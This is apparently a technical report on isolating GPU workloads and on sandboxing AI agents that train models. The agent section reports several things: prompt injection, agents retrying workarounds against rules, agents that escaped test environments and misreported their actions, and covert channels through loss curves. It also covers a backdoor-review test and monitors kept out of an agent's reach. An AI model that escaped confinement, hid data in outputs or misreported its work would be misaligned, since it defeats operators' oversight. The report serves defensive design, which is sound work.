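MIG works only on some cards, and an operator cannot freely resize its instances. Pavlidakis and colleagues built Guardian to share any NVIDIA GPU more flexibly. Only one trusted process, the manager, can access the GPU, and all jobs send their requests to the manager. It gives each job a contiguous range of GPU memory and checks every transfer between that range and main memory.

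The jobs' GPU programs run together in one address space, so Guardian also has to stop them from reaching each other's ranges. To do this, it modifies their PTX code, the portable form of a GPU program, before they run. Each range's size is a power of two, so Guardian needs only two extra instructions to keep an address inside it. Suppose a job has 1,024 bytes starting at address 4,096 and tries to read address 5,130, 10 bytes past the end. Guardian changes the address to 4,106, 10 bytes past the start. The job may get a wrong value from its own memory, but it can't read or damage another job's.

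This made programs written with PyTorch and the older framework Caffe 4% to 12% slower than normal, and 9% slower on average. Checking each address and reporting violations slowed them far more. Because several jobs can run at once, a group of jobs still finished 37% sooner than with time-slicing. That makes Guardian attractive where many small jobs would otherwise wait for each other.

Guardian also addresses the excess access described earlier, since a job that sends everything through the manager does not need to open the GPU's device files. But this makes the manager a valuable target, because a flaw in it could expose every job. Guardian leaves some kinds of memory unprotected, including the managed memory that the CPU and GPU share, and does not try to stop side channels. It would also need changes to handle code that Triton compiles at run time, because that code does not reach the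 driver as PTX.

GIFT, a newer system described in *Here is a GIFT* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026), applies software isolation to a narrower problem, separating the users of one language model service. The GPU often processes these users' requests together, and operating-system controls can't separate them because they all belong to the same job. The researchers showed the danger with vLLM, a program that serves models. They first took over an old version by exploiting a known flaw that let them run their own code. They then made the model greet a user called Bob as "Alice", leaking private data from another user's prompt.

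GIFT encrypts each user's data with a separate key, so the serving program handles only encrypted text. A small monitor in its own virtual machine holds the keys and controls the GPU. It runs only GPU programs that the operator has registered, and it tracks which user owns each region of GPU memory. The monitor can detect when a GPU program would mix two users' data by using rules that GIFT worked out in advance, and this doesn't slow the GPU program itself.

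Shi and colleagues measured a throughput loss of at most 5% with GIFT. A version that also uses confidential computing, to protect users from the service's owner, lost up to 10.7%. Like Guardian, GIFT does not protect against side channels. It suits model serving better than research training, because serving runs the same few GPU programs repeatedly, while research would keep producing programs that nobody has registered.

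## Virtual machines and dedicated GPU servers

Operators can avoid most leaks between jobs on one GPU by giving each job a whole card. If they also put the job and its card in a virtual machine, NVIDIA's kernel driver runs inside that machine instead of on the host. Operators can then allow every driver command, process file and container flag without working out which ones the job needs, and rely on the virtual machine to protect everything outside it.

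### How a GPU moves into a virtual machine

Kata Containers is an open-source project that runs each Kubernetes pod in its own small virtual machine. The operating system and programs inside that machine are the guest. According to Kata Containers, an NVIDIA GPU reaches a job roughly like this:

1. A program on the host binds the GPU to vfio-pci, a Linux driver that does no computing with the card and only makes it available to virtual machines. The host no longer offers a /dev/nvidia0 file for that GPU.
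2. Kubernetes picks a free GPU for the pod. Kata looks up the card's address and starts QEMU, the program that runs the virtual machine, with the card attached.
3. The host's kernel sets up the IOMMU so that the GPU can reach the guest's memory but no other part of main memory.
4. The guest boots its own Linux kernel. Its first program finds the GPU, loads NVIDIA's kernel modules, creates the device files and initializes the card.
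5. An agent in the guest adds the device files and NVIDIA's libraries to the container and starts the job.

The job then opens /dev/nvidia0 and sends ioctls as usual, but they go to the guest's driver.

The IOMMU can check only traffic that passes through it, and PCIe devices can sometimes bypass it by sending data directly to each other. NVIDIA's *Deploy with Kata Containers* therefore also requires Access Control Services, a hardware feature that can force such traffic through the IOMMU.

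Guests can be much smaller than an ordinary Linux installation. Kata's build process copies only the files that GPU jobs need into the guest. For its GPU sandboxes, Docker supplies only two of NVIDIA's five kernel modules, nvidia and nvidia-uvm.

### Which flaws stay in the guest

An attacker who exploits a driver flaw under passthrough gains control of the guest's kernel, whereas in an ordinary container the same flaw can expose the host. *CUDA de Grâce* (Palmiotti and Lovejoy, 2025) demonstrated a container escape through NVIDIA's driver. The same exploit would have gained the attacker little in a virtual machine that held only the attacker's own job.

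Flaws in container setup should stay inside the guest too, because Kata prepares the GPU's files and libraries there. GPUBreach, the Rowhammer attack that worked through the kernel driver, should also be contained, since that driver is no longer on the host. This is an inference from how the attack works, as nobody appears to have tested it in this setup.

An attacker with full control of the guest can still try to break out through the hypervisor, either through QEMU or through the host code that manages the GPU. This code is a much smaller target than a whole Linux kernel, but hypervisors also have flaws. NHN Cloud found malware on its hypervisors, though it has not explained how the attacker reached them, and AI agents have escaped from virtual machines in tests.

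The GPU's firmware is also exposed, because the guest operates the card directly. Red Hat explains that on NVIDIA's confidential-computing GPUs, part of the chip checks that the firmware is genuine before the operating system can use the card. This check stops a tenant from installing altered firmware, but it can't detect a flaw in NVIDIA's own firmware.

A virtual machine also doesn't limit what a job can do inside it. If the guest holds a password for the company's storage, a hostile job can use it without attacking the hypervisor. The operator still has to decide which data, credentials and network connections to give the guest.

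### Blocking the links between GPUs

In servers with eight GPUs, NVLink usually connects the cards through chips called NVSwitches. This traffic bypasses the IOMMU, so if two customers share the server, another mechanism has to isolate their GPUs from each other. The guide *NVIDIA Fabric Manager* (2019, last revised September 2026) describes three ways to do this.

Full passthrough gives each virtual machine its GPUs and some of the switches. On A100 servers, a virtual machine gets half of each GPU's links if it has four GPUs and a sixth if it has two. On H100 and newer servers, a virtual machine can have either one GPU or all eight.

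Before starting a guest on a shared server, the hypervisor has to reset the guest's GPUs and switches and then block every link that leads outside their group. It also has to stop the guest's other devices from reaching the switches, because they could undo those blocks. NVIDIA tells operators not to reset the GPUs again before the guest starts, presumably because that would remove the blocks on them.

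In the **shared switch** method, the guests get only GPUs, and a separate, trusted virtual machine manages the switches. NVIDIA recommends this method because it supports groups of one, two, four or eight GPUs at full NVLink speed. If the trusted machine crashes, running jobs continue, but the operator can't start or end a group until it is running again.

This method adds a mechanism that all tenants share. From the H100 on, the guests' GPUs send special packets over NVLink to the trusted machine, and the software there must handle packets from every tenant. That software is much smaller than the full kernel driver, but a flaw in it could affect everyone on the server.

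**The vGPU method** keeps the physical GPUs and switches on the host and gives each guest virtual functions, which are parts of a GPU that look like separate devices. This makes NVIDIA's software on the host part of the boundary again.

An operator should check that the blocks work. NVIDIA supplies a tool that lists which GPUs can reach each other, and recommends running it whenever a group starts or ends. But the tool doesn't support the newer B200 and B300 servers, so their operators have to find another way to check.

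To split an eight-GPU server into two virtual machines with four GPUs each, an operator also has to write custom software to control the switches, according to NVIDIA's *Known Limitations*. Kubernetes' *Fabric Manager partitioning* describes an optional feature that may remove some of this work. An operator who gives all eight GPUs to one customer does not need this software.

### What one tenant can leave for the next

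Some providers rent out the physical server with no hypervisor of their own, an arrangement called bare metal. No other customer uses the machine during the rental, but another may rent the same machine afterward.

Servers have a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer that lets administrators remotely turn the server on or off, open a console and install firmware. Reinstalling the operating system doesn't change the BMC's firmware. Eclypsium, a company that sells firmware security, showed in 2019 that a customer could leave malicious code in this firmware, and that the code would survive if the provider didn't rewrite the firmware between customers.

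The problem persists. At DEF CON, Demirkapi (2025) described in *Metal-as-a-Disservice* how decades-old weaknesses in firmware and networks can expose many customers of bare-metal clouds that run machine learning jobs. For *Too Close to the Metal*, Katchinskiy and Kadkoda (2026) tested GPU providers as paying customers. From rented servers, they reached the server's own BMC, the InfiniBand network, shared storage and the cluster's internal address service. They do not give the number of affected providers in their announcement, so it is hard to tell how common the problem is.

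A virtual machine helps even when only one customer uses the server, because the guest normally has no direct connection to the BMC. It also lets the provider decide which network cards the customer can access. The safest common arrangement is therefore one virtual machine per server, with all of the server's GPUs assigned to it. The provider should still reset the GPUs between customers and check the firmware stored on the cards, which a reset doesn't rewrite.

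### What Fly.io spent and why it withdrew

Fly.io, a small public cloud, ordinarily runs each customer's container in a virtual machine that starts in milliseconds. It tried to extend this product by renting out single GPUs inside virtual machines, and its *We Were Wrong About GPUs* (2025) is an unusually frank account of what happened.

Fly.io normally uses Firecracker, a very small hypervisor with no GPU support. For GPUs, it chose Intel's Cloud Hypervisor, a similar program that can pass a physical GPU to a virtual machine. Fly.io's security team still considered a GPU "just about the worst case hardware peripheral", because it runs customers' own programs and transfers data directly to and from memory and other GPUs.

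The company therefore kept GPU customers on separate servers, so that an escape would not reach its ordinary customers. It also paid two outside firms, Atredis and Tetrel, for large security assessments. Braun (2025), the company's director of security, promised to share the conclusions with other providers in the talk *Shared-GPU Security Learnings from Fly.io*.

Fly.io also wanted to sell fractions of a GPU but could not get this to work. NVIDIA's software for virtual GPUs did not support Cloud Hypervisor. Fly.io's engineers spent months trying to make it work, and at one point edited the closed-source driver files so that the driver would treat their hypervisor as QEMU. MIG did not help because, as far as they could tell, it made slices available to the host's driver, not as devices that could be assigned to a guest.

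Fly.io's months of failed driver work resulted from requiring both strong isolation and millisecond starts. NVIDIA had suggested an ordinary Kubernetes cluster whose customers share one kernel, but Fly.io rejected that for security reasons. Fly.io thought it could have defended QEMU on security grounds and got NVIDIA's drivers working with it, but QEMU would have started too slowly for its product.

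| Cost to Fly.io | Main cause |
|---|---|
| Two outside assessments | Security |
| Separate, poorly used GPU servers | Security, made worse by weak demand |
| Months of failed work on virtual GPUs | Security combined with the need for fast starts |
| GPUs that too few customers rented | Weak demand |

Fly.io calls weak demand the biggest problem. Most developers wanted to use a language model rather than run a GPU, and they could get one from OpenAI or Anthropic through a simple interface. Customers doing serious AI work wanted clusters of H100s. Fly.io found steady customers for one mid-range card, the L40S, but too few to drive its business. It estimates that security concerns delayed it by only a couple of months, and doubts that anything it could have done would have made the product succeed.

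That judgment is convincing, but if the GPU fractions had worked, Fly.io could have offered developers something much cheaper, and some of the missing demand might have appeared. The company says it can't prove that those customers exist. Low use of the separate servers also partly reflects weak demand, because a popular service would have filled them.

Fly.io told customers in the 2025 post that it was not getting rid of GPUs, but it did so in 2026. In the forum thread *GPU migration*, a customer quoted an email that gave 31 July 2026 as the end date. *Getting Started with Fly GPUs* carries a notice that GPUs will be unavailable after 1 August, without giving a reason. The customer who quoted the email had built a document-processing service on L40S cards and now had to move it. Another customer had already moved to RunPod.

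### Kata Containers and Docker's GPU sandboxes

Fly.io built much of its system itself, but operators can now get GPU passthrough from Kata Containers, which suits clusters, or from Docker's sandboxes, which can run an AI coding agent on a single machine.

| | Kata Containers with NVIDIA's software | Docker's GPU sandboxes |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Supported by NVIDIA | Experimental |
| Sharing one GPU between guests | No | No |
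| Several GPUs in one guest | Yes, with restrictions | Instructions cover a single GPU |
| Host requirements | IOMMU, Access Control Services and no NVIDIA driver | x86-64 Linux, IOMMU and a GPU that nothing else is using |
| Other GPU jobs on the host | Only other Kata jobs | Possible on other GPUs |

Docker requires an unused GPU, which rules out many personal computers because their only GPU also drives the screen. The user also has to build a package of driver files that matches Docker's guest kernel and rebuild it after every upgrade of Docker's software, which is tolerable for one workstation but tedious for fifty.

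How many GPUs a Kata container can use depends on whose version of Kata it runs on. In 2025 NVIDIA's *GPU Operator with Kata Containers* allowed only one GPU per container. NVIDIA's current instructions support several, but require assigning all of a machine's GPUs to one virtual machine. If that rule applies as written, a job that needs one GPU on an eight-GPU server leaves seven idle. Red Hat's version, as of May 2026, lets a pod use several GPUs in ordinary mode but only one in confidential mode. Kata's own documentation describes confidential pods with either one GPU or all eight.

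Kata may eventually let pods use part of a GPU. Superuser reports that at a 2025 conference, NVIDIA engineer Zvonko Kaiser described pods that use MIG slices or time-shared parts of a GPU. NVIDIA's instructions for Kata still exclude vGPU, so an operator shouldn't plan on using fractions of a GPU until NVIDIA supports them.

A virtual machine with GPU passthrough starts more slowly than an ordinary container. *MQFQ-Sticky* (2025) measured one TensorFlow program in a container, where NVIDIA's setup step added more than 1.5 seconds and loading GPU libraries added another 1.5. *Slow PCI initialization during VM boot* (Augustin, 2024) reported that a guest with four passed-through GPUs on an H100 server took about two minutes to boot. Augustin used QEMU without Kata, but Kata's GPU guests also run on QEMU.

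Most of that time went on mapping the GPUs' very large memory regions into the guest, which suggests that the delay is not inherent to virtualization. When Augustin detached the GPUs and attached them again to a running guest, each took less than five seconds. A later kernel change removed about half of the excess delay. Augustin's *VM boots slowly with large-BAR GPU Passthrough due to pci/probe.c redundancy* reports that the start fell from two and a half minutes to one and a half in one test, and that a further settings change can make it much faster.

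Passthrough can make driver updates easier. With Kata, the driver is part of the guest's image, so each new job can start with the patched driver while older jobs finish. The operator still has to stop jobs to update the host, because NVIDIA doesn't support moving a running guest with a passed-through GPU to another machine.

### How much slower jobs run

Once a job has started, passthrough slows GPU work very little because the guest uses the physical GPU directly. Work on the CPU can slow down more.

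In *MaLV-OS*, Bitchebe and Balmau (2025) trained three models on a server with eight V100 GPUs, first directly and then in a virtual machine with the same number of processor cores and the same amount of memory. Training took 13% longer on average in the virtual machine. The largest slowdown was 37%, for a model that finds kidney tumors in three-dimensional scans, when it used all eight GPUs. Its images need a lot of preparation on the processor, and adding GPUs doesn't speed that up.

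IBM got a better result on Vela, its cluster for training language models. *The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* (2024) reports that a translation model processed 147,000 words per second running directly on a server with eight A100s and 140,000 in a virtual machine, a loss of about 5%. Other models slowed by 0% to 5%.

The two results are compatible because text needs much less preparation than medical scans and IBM's engineers tuned their virtual machines carefully. Performance was poor with default settings, and tuning made the network between machines two to ten times faster. The engineers used larger memory pages and showed the guest which processors, GPUs and network cards were close together, so that NVIDIA's software could choose fast paths. An operator who tries passthrough with default settings may therefore blame virtualization for a slowdown that better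 settings would mostly remove.

Some of the tuning gives up a little isolation. IBM switched on Address Translation Services, which lets a device cache address translations from the IOMMU and skip the full check on later accesses. Malicious device firmware could exploit the skipped check. The risk is small when one trusted team has the whole server, but a provider with unknown customers has more reason to consider it before copying IBM's settings.

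### Who can afford the boundary

The fourth claim in the case against least privilege, that outer boundaries do not remove the risk at acceptable cost, is mostly wrong for an organization that trains large models on whole servers. If a run takes 100 hours on eight A100s, a 5% slowdown adds five hours, or about $164 at the lower of the Amazon prices that Bitchebe and Balmau quote. A two-minute boot makes no practical difference. In exchange, a flaw in NVIDIA's driver no longer gives an attacker direct access to the host.

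IBM's staff constantly move servers between training and serving models, and virtual machines let them do it in minutes, which gave IBM a reason to use them even apart from security. Virtual machines also suit cloud providers that rent whole GPUs or whole servers, since their customers already expect to pay for complete cards.

The slowdown is harder to accept when jobs spend much of their time preparing data. A 37% slowdown would add 37 hours to the tumor model's 100-hour run, or about $900 at Amazon's price for eight V100s. Preparing the images once and saving the results would avoid much of that, as long as the researchers don't change the preparation for every run.

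Starting a new guest for each request takes a minute or two, which is longer than a user will wait, so the provider has to keep guests running. Each one holds a whole GPU while it waits for requests. Bitchebe and Balmau found that even busy training jobs used the GPUs only 18% to 62% of the time, and passthrough doesn't let another guest use them when they are idle.

The university department with one GPU and ten students is even worse off. Passthrough can protect the department's server, but only one student can use the GPU at a time. A queue works well for overnight jobs but badly for ten people who each want to try something for five minutes before a deadline, so the fourth claim holds for them. They could share the card through gVisor, whose weaker isolation is probably good enough among students who know each other. It isn't good enough for strangers who rent slices of a GPU by the minute,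 and Fly.io never found an affordable way to serve them.

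## AI agents that train models

Until recently, people wrote nearly every training job, but AI agents now write some of them. An agent is a language model that runs commands, reads the output and decides what to run next, often for hours without supervision. It needs the same device files, compilers and caches as a human researcher, but the operator knows less about what it will do with them. Even an agent that fails at its task may have run code on the company's machines before anyone checks its work.

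### What changes when an agent writes the job

An operator can confine a web server by recording what it does for a week and then blocking everything else. This doesn't work for an agent that writes new programs, because the operator can't record what a program does before it exists. NVIDIA (2026) warns that agents on long tasks may download code, build new tools and request more privileges. Human researchers do the same, so short lists of allowed commands already work poorly on research clusters.

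With an agent, the operator also can't be sure whose instructions the code follows. According to CNCF's *OpenShell on Kubernetes* (2026), agents often act on text they pulled from the internet a minute earlier. An attacker may have planted instructions in that text, and an employee's agent can then carry them out with the employee's access. This attack is known as prompt injection.

Agents also keep trying after a refusal. Suppose one workaround in a thousand would get past a badly written rule. A person who tries five has a 0.5% chance of getting past it, while an agent that tries 500 has a 39% chance. These figures assume independent attempts, which real ones aren't, and a good rule may have no gap at all. But a rule that only has to discourage people can be much weaker than one that has to withstand an agent.

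GPU software makes these agents even harder to confine because its errors are vague. When CUDA fails with error 304, the agent cannot tell whether it made a mistake, the driver is broken or the sandbox blocked an operation on purpose. Trying other settings, paths and system calls is ordinary debugging, but it looks much like an attack. Blocked operations are therefore poor evidence that an agent has been compromised. A web server that suddenly tries to open forbidden files has probably been hacked, but an agent may do so several times a day while debugging.

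An agent can break out of confinement without being malicious. When NVIDIA (2026) launched its agent safety platform in September, it cited reports from several leading AI companies that agents had broken out of test environments. NVIDIA attributed the escapes to a combination of tools, time and ambiguous instructions, not to any single new ability. Some of the agents also misreported what they had done, so an operator needs records that the agent did not write.

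### How OpenShell restricts an agent

OpenShell, NVIDIA's sandbox for agents, has four main parts. The gateway creates sandboxes and manages their policies. The sandbox holds the agent and restricts its files and processes. The supervisor checks the agent's outgoing requests and controls its use of passwords and keys. The policy prover, the newest part, checks mathematically that a policy stays within the limits the organization has set. NVIDIA stresses that enforcement happens outside the agent's process, where nothing the model writes can influence it.

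The restrictions come in four layers, which NVIDIA describes in its security guide.

| Layer | What it limits | Can the operator change it while the agent runs? |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Paths the agent can read or change | No |
| Processes | System calls and user privileges | No |
| Network | Which programs can contact which addresses | Yes |
| Model calls | Which models the agent can use, and who holds the keys | Yes |

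The network layer matters most for an agent that installs packages. An installer the agent runs can connect only to OpenShell's proxy, because the sandbox has no other route out. The proxy checks the address, the port and the program making the connection. If the policy doesn't list that combination, the proxy blocks the request and shows it to the operator. The proxy also records a fingerprint of the program on first use and refuses the connection if someone later replaces the file.

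When an operator approves a request, the policy stays wider until someone destroys the sandbox. That is convenient for exploratory work, but an agent that is refused twenty times in a morning needs a person to make twenty decisions. The policy prover could help if the organization also applies its ceiling to approvals.

The defaults are looser than they appear. Once the proxy allows a connection, it doesn't inspect individual requests unless the operator turns inspection on, so an agent allowed to download from a code-hosting site may also be able to upload there. Even with inspection on, the proxy logs requests that break the rules but doesn't block them until the operator turns on blocking separately. NVIDIA advises watching the log first, because blocking straight away may break the agent's work. If the operator then forgets to turn on blocking, the proxy will record a leak but won't stop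 it.

The layer for model calls is stricter. The agent sends its requests to a local address, and the gateway adds the AI provider's key outside the sandbox. While running, a hijacked agent can still misuse the model, but it can't steal the key for use elsewhere.

### OpenShell with a GPU

OpenShell's GPU roadmap lists three uses for a GPU inside a sandbox: developing CUDA kernels, testing GPU software and fine-tuning models (training an existing model further on new data). All three involve code that the agent has just written or installed.

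Giving a sandbox GPU access weakens its protection. The sandbox gets a writable /proc, and it may also have to run without a user namespace. In April, mrunalp (2026) added user namespaces as an option for Kubernetes, off by default, with a warning when an operator combines them with a GPU, because nobody had verified that the two work together.

A more serious problem is that in an ordinary container, NVIDIA's driver runs in the same kernel that enforces the file and process rules. A job that takes over the kernel through a driver flaw can switch those rules off, so adding more Landlock rules would not help. The same job can also reach the proxy and the gateway's keys if they are on the same machine.

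OpenShell can avoid this by running the sandbox in a virtual machine. NVIDIA's *Sandbox Compute Drivers* describes a MicroVM option, which uses QEMU for GPU sandboxes on Linux. On Kubernetes, an operator can select Kata Containers through a configuration field that NVIDIA labels experimental. OpenShell's developers have also described their virtual machine support as experimental, so the safest GPU setting is one of the less tested ones.

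NVIDIA no longer controls OpenShell alone. On 10 November, Barkley (2026) announced in *NVIDIA Expands Open Source Commitment With OpenShell Donation and New AI Infrastructure* that the company was contributing the project to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which also hosts Kubernetes. OpenShell enters at the foundation's "Sandbox" stage, which is for experimental projects that few organizations have tested in production. The stage's name does not refer to isolation.

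### The critical flaws of August 2026

A sandbox is also software that an agent can attack. On 25 August 2026 NVIDIA announced 18 flaws in OpenShell and NemoClaw, its product for setting up agents, according to Security NEXT's *NVIDIA「NemoClaw」「OpenShell」に複数脆弱性* (2026). Six were in OpenShell, two of them critical, with a severity of 9.9 out of 10.

CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-65093* (2026) describes one of the two critical flaws as a sandbox escape that could let an attacker run code and gain privileges. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-65093* (2026) classifies it as an uncontrolled search path, meaning that software looks for a file in a place an attacker may be able to influence, and lists versions up to 0.0.33 as affected. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-65083* (2026) describes the other flaw as an incomplete list of forbidden inputs in the interface that creates sandboxes.

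The scores are based on an attacker who already has limited privileges and needs no help from a user. A sandboxed agent fits that description well for the escape. The danger from the flaw in the creation interface depends on whether the agent can reach that interface, which most agents have no reason to do.

Neither description involves a GPU, so removing the GPU from an agent's sandbox would not have prevented what they describe. The incomplete denylist is the kind of mistake that Saltzer and Schroeder wanted to avoid by denying access by default. OpenShell's system-call filter is also a denylist, although the flaw was elsewhere.

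### One fine-tuning task in three designs

Suppose a company asks an agent to fine-tune an open model with 8 billion parameters on its customer-support transcripts. The agent has access to a server with eight A100 GPUs. It needs the model, the transcripts, some Python packages and a connection to the language model that drives it. The work takes ten hours, but the GPUs are busy for three. The agent spends the rest of the time reading, writing code or waiting for replies.

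The simplest arrangement puts the agent and the GPUs in one container. Winninger (2026), in *Steerability via constraints*, used it for GPU work on a single developer's laptop. The container runs without root, has a read-only file system and no Linux capabilities, and can start at most 200 processes. A script gives the agent's user access to the GPU's device files at the start of a session and revokes it at the end. All network traffic goes through a proxy that allows only a short list of sites.

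Winninger considers containers a weaker boundary than virtual machines, and uses them only for jobs that need a GPU. Everything else runs in a virtual machine. Passing the GPU to a virtual machine would have been too inconvenient, and the laptop's graphics chip supports neither MIG nor vGPU. Winninger accepts that this setup does not contain an attacker who takes over the driver. This is a reasonable compromise for a laptop, but it leaves the jobs with the largest attack surface behind the weaker boundary.

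In the company's case, a driver flaw would expose the whole server. That may be tolerable if the server does nothing else and holds no other data, but it isn't if ten other teams use it.

When the agent and the GPUs are in the same virtual machine, a driver flaw gives the agent control of only the guest. The network filter should stay outside the virtual machine, because a program that controls the guest's kernel can turn off any filter there. Winninger's virtual machine is set up this way, with its own firewall off and the host doing all the filtering.

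The agent still has both the transcripts and an internet connection, so if somebody hijacks it through a web page, it can send the transcripts to any permitted site that accepts uploads. The virtual machine also keeps all eight GPUs for the full ten hours, and the seven hours they are idle cost about $230 at the Amazon price that Bitchebe and Balmau quote.

**The agent in a sandbox without a GPU.** Here the agent writes the code but a separate service, the runner, executes it:

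1. The agent writes the training program and tries it on the CPU with a tiny model and invented transcripts.
2. It submits the code with a short form giving the number of GPUs, a time limit and the name of an approved dataset.
3. The runner checks the form and starts a new virtual machine with the GPUs, a read-only copy of the transcripts and an output folder. The machine has no internet connection and no passwords.
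4. When the job ends, the runner stores the finished model where the agent can't change it and sends back a limited log.
5. The runner deletes the virtual machine.

| | One container | One virtual machine | Separate runner |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent can reach | Transcripts, permitted sites, the host's GPU driver | Transcripts, permitted sites, the guest's GPU driver | Permitted sites, the submission form, returned logs |
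| What the training code can reach | The same as the agent | The same as the agent | Transcripts, output folder, the runner guest's GPU driver |
| What a driver flaw exposes | The host and everything on it | The guest | The runner's guest, for one job |
| GPUs while the agent is thinking | Idle | Idle | Free for other jobs |
| Wait before a test run | Seconds | Seconds, once the guest has started | A minute or two |

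The runner comes closest to least privilege because it gives only the agent access to the internet and only the training code access to the GPU and transcripts. The agent's sandbox can also keep every restriction that CUDA would loosen, including a read-only /proc and a user namespace. When the agent retries after a refusal, it tests the submission form and OpenShell but not NVIDIA's driver.

Starting a new guest virtual machine for each run suits some uses better than others. An agent developing a CUDA kernel compiles, measures and changes it perhaps a hundred times in a session. At two minutes per start, a new guest for each attempt would add more than three hours. Such an agent probably needs its own virtual machine with a GPU, preferably one cheap card, and no confidential data.

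### What the runner still has to handle

The agent's code remains untrusted when it moves to a runner, because it can attack the driver from there just as it could from the agent's own machine. A runner that executes submissions in ordinary containers on a shared server would have the same weakness as the single container, so the runner needs a virtual machine or a server of its own.

The operator should also supply the container image. If the agent can submit a whole image, it can reach the privileged tools that set up GPU containers, in which Wiz found flaws. Letting the agent choose packages from an approved collection is safer, but installing a package may still run its author's code, so installation should happen inside the guest, without privileges on the host.

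The submission form connects an untrusted program to a privileged service, and one of OpenShell's two critical flaws was in an interface like this. A form with four fields, each accepting only listed values, is easier to check than one that passes settings on to Kubernetes.

Results are harder to restrict because the training code has read the transcripts and its log goes back to an agent with internet access. The log can therefore act as what Lampson called a covert channel. Even a plain loss curve, which shows how the model's error falls during training, can carry a message. A curve with 1,000 points of four bytes each can hold 4,000 bytes, enough for 125 encryption keys of 256 bits. Rounding every point to three digits leaves about 1,250 bytes, enough for about 39 keys. A rounded curve carries far less than free text, so copying thousands of transcripts this way would be very slow, but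 the channel stays open, and the agent gets another curve with each job it submits.

The company could send the agent only a final score, but that would make the agent's debugging much harder. For most customer-support data, rounding the curves and capping the number of jobs seems a sensible compromise. For medical records, a person should probably read the results before the agent does.

Some model formats can contain code that runs when someone loads the file, so whoever evaluates the finished model should use a format that stores only numbers or load the file in another sandbox. The weights can also hold memorized transcripts. If the runner keeps compiled code between jobs to save time, one submission may be able to plant code for the next, so each agent needs its own cache.

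Winninger tested whether reviewing code before it runs would catch 11 backdoors hidden in a program of about 500 lines that evaluates a language model. A small open model, Gemma 4 e4b, reviewed the program one function at a time. It found 6 of the 11 backdoors when the program was written in ordinary Python. It found 10 when the program followed strict rules about types and documentation and the reviewer received extra documentation from a lookup tool. The one it missed made the program silently skip certain records, a kind of change that would also be hard to notice in a training job.

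This is encouraging but thin evidence, as Winninger acknowledges. In an earlier version where the model reviewed each function only once, it found 4 of 8 backdoors in the strict code and 5 of 8 in the ordinary code. Winninger also specified the backdoors by hand, while a capable agent could design one to evade the reviewer. A training job also brings in PyTorch and dozens of other packages, which contain far more than 500 lines. Review can catch some bad submissions before they waste GPU time, but the virtual machine has to contain the ones that review misses.

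### How GPU evaluations confine their agents

Researchers who test how well agents do machine learning have had to solve the same problem, mostly by using containers. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury et al., 2024) gave agents 75 past machine learning competitions, each in a Docker container with a single A10 GPU. In *RE-Bench* (2024), METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, gave agents direct use of up to six H100s. One RE-Bench task is to write a faster GPU program. This requires running and measuring code in quick cycles, which a separate runner would slow down.

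*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, is closer to the separate runner. The agent works in a container with an A10 GPU. The evaluators then copy its code to a new virtual machine with another A10 and run it from the beginning, so that the agent can't earn credit by typing in the expected results. The new machine also starts with nothing from the agent's session except the submitted code. A company could use much the same procedure for security if it removed the GPU from the agent's container.

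A container is less risky in these tests than on a company's shared server, because the evaluator can rent a machine for one test and delete it afterward, and the data are usually public. The evaluator mainly needs to protect the correct answers, the keys for paid services and the rest of the internet. In published tests, AI agents have escaped from containers with known weaknesses or careless settings, and sometimes from virtual machines, but have failed to escape from some hardened, up-to-date setups.

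Testing an agent's ability fairly requires giving it broad access, so evaluators may loosen restrictions that a company should keep. Using an evaluation's container settings for everyday work would be a mistake, like copying a GPU vendor's longest Docker command, because either can grant access the work doesn't need.

### Monitoring from separate hardware

NVIDIA's Open Agent Safety Platform, announced on 28 September 2026, adds a monitor that runs on a separate processor from the agent. OpenShell runs on NVIDIA's Vera CPUs, while the monitor, NVIDIA Sentry (unrelated to gVisor's Sentry), runs on a BlueField-4, a network card with its own processor and memory. This is meant to prevent an agent that takes over the host's kernel from switching off the monitor.

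According to NVIDIA (2026), Sentry monitors an agent's traffic through a proxy on a BlueField card, which sits on the machine's only path to the language model. The proxy inspects traffic in both directions and applies the operator's rules. Sentry also examines the memory of the agent's container or small virtual machine, which may reveal an intrusion that doesn't show up in the traffic. NVIDIA says that if Sentry detects a violation, it can cut the agent off within milliseconds.

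Cutting off an agent's access to its model is a strong measure against the agent, which can't decide what to do next without the model. It is less effective against a program the agent has already started. A training job runs for hours without calling a language model, and an exploit for a driver flaw would not need to call one either. If the job runs on a separate runner, the card beside the agent would monitor the agent writing and submitting the code, but not the job running on the other machine.

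The GPU machines could have their own monitor running on BlueField-4, which NVIDIA builds into both the GPU and CPU trays of its Vera Rubin systems. It is less clear how much of a GPU job the monitor could observe, because much of the work goes straight from the program to the GPU through queues in memory, and the results stay in the GPU's own memory. Watching the host's memory might reveal that someone had altered the host's kernel, which would be valuable after a driver exploit, but it probably wouldn't show what a GPU program was computing. Confidential computing would make monitoring even harder.

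Nearly all public information about the platform comes from NVIDIA, which sells the processors and cards it runs on. That includes the claim, reported in TechSpot's *Nvidia launches safety platform to stop AI agents going rogue* (2026), that the platform could have prevented a hack of the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The trade publication LeMagIT's *Avec OpenShell, Nvidia applique la logique « zero trust » aux agents IA* (2026) is a partial exception. It welcomes the use of familiar components but says the cost and management effort look high.

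Putting the monitor out of the agent's reach is a sound principle, and it doesn't require a BlueField card. A company that already runs its agents in virtual machines can put the network proxy and logs on a different server, where a hijacked agent can't rewrite the logs. Without the card, the company would lose the view into the agent's memory and might react more slowly. For the fine-tuning task, a separate runner would probably be a better use of the money, because it keeps the transcripts away from the agent.

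## How AI labs and GPU clouds secure training clusters

A company that fine-tunes one model can start a fresh virtual machine for each job, but a leading AI lab runs many experiments at once on clusters that also hold its unreleased models. The most valuable data on these clusters are the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who copies them can run the model without the lab's safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic have both described how they protect their clusters. They write mostly about controls around a job, such as who can open stored weights and which networks the job can reach, and much less about what the job may do on its own server.

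### Access rules at OpenAI in 2024

OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes research clusters in Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI managed with Kubernetes. It presents these controls as current practice:

- Kubernetes roles limited what researchers' jobs could do, and admission rules limited their containers' privileges.
- The network blocked outbound connections except to listed destinations.
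- Anyone who wanted to open storage holding unreleased weights needed approval from more than one person, and the access expired after a set time.
- Engineers needed more than one approval to merge changes to the code that configures the clusters.
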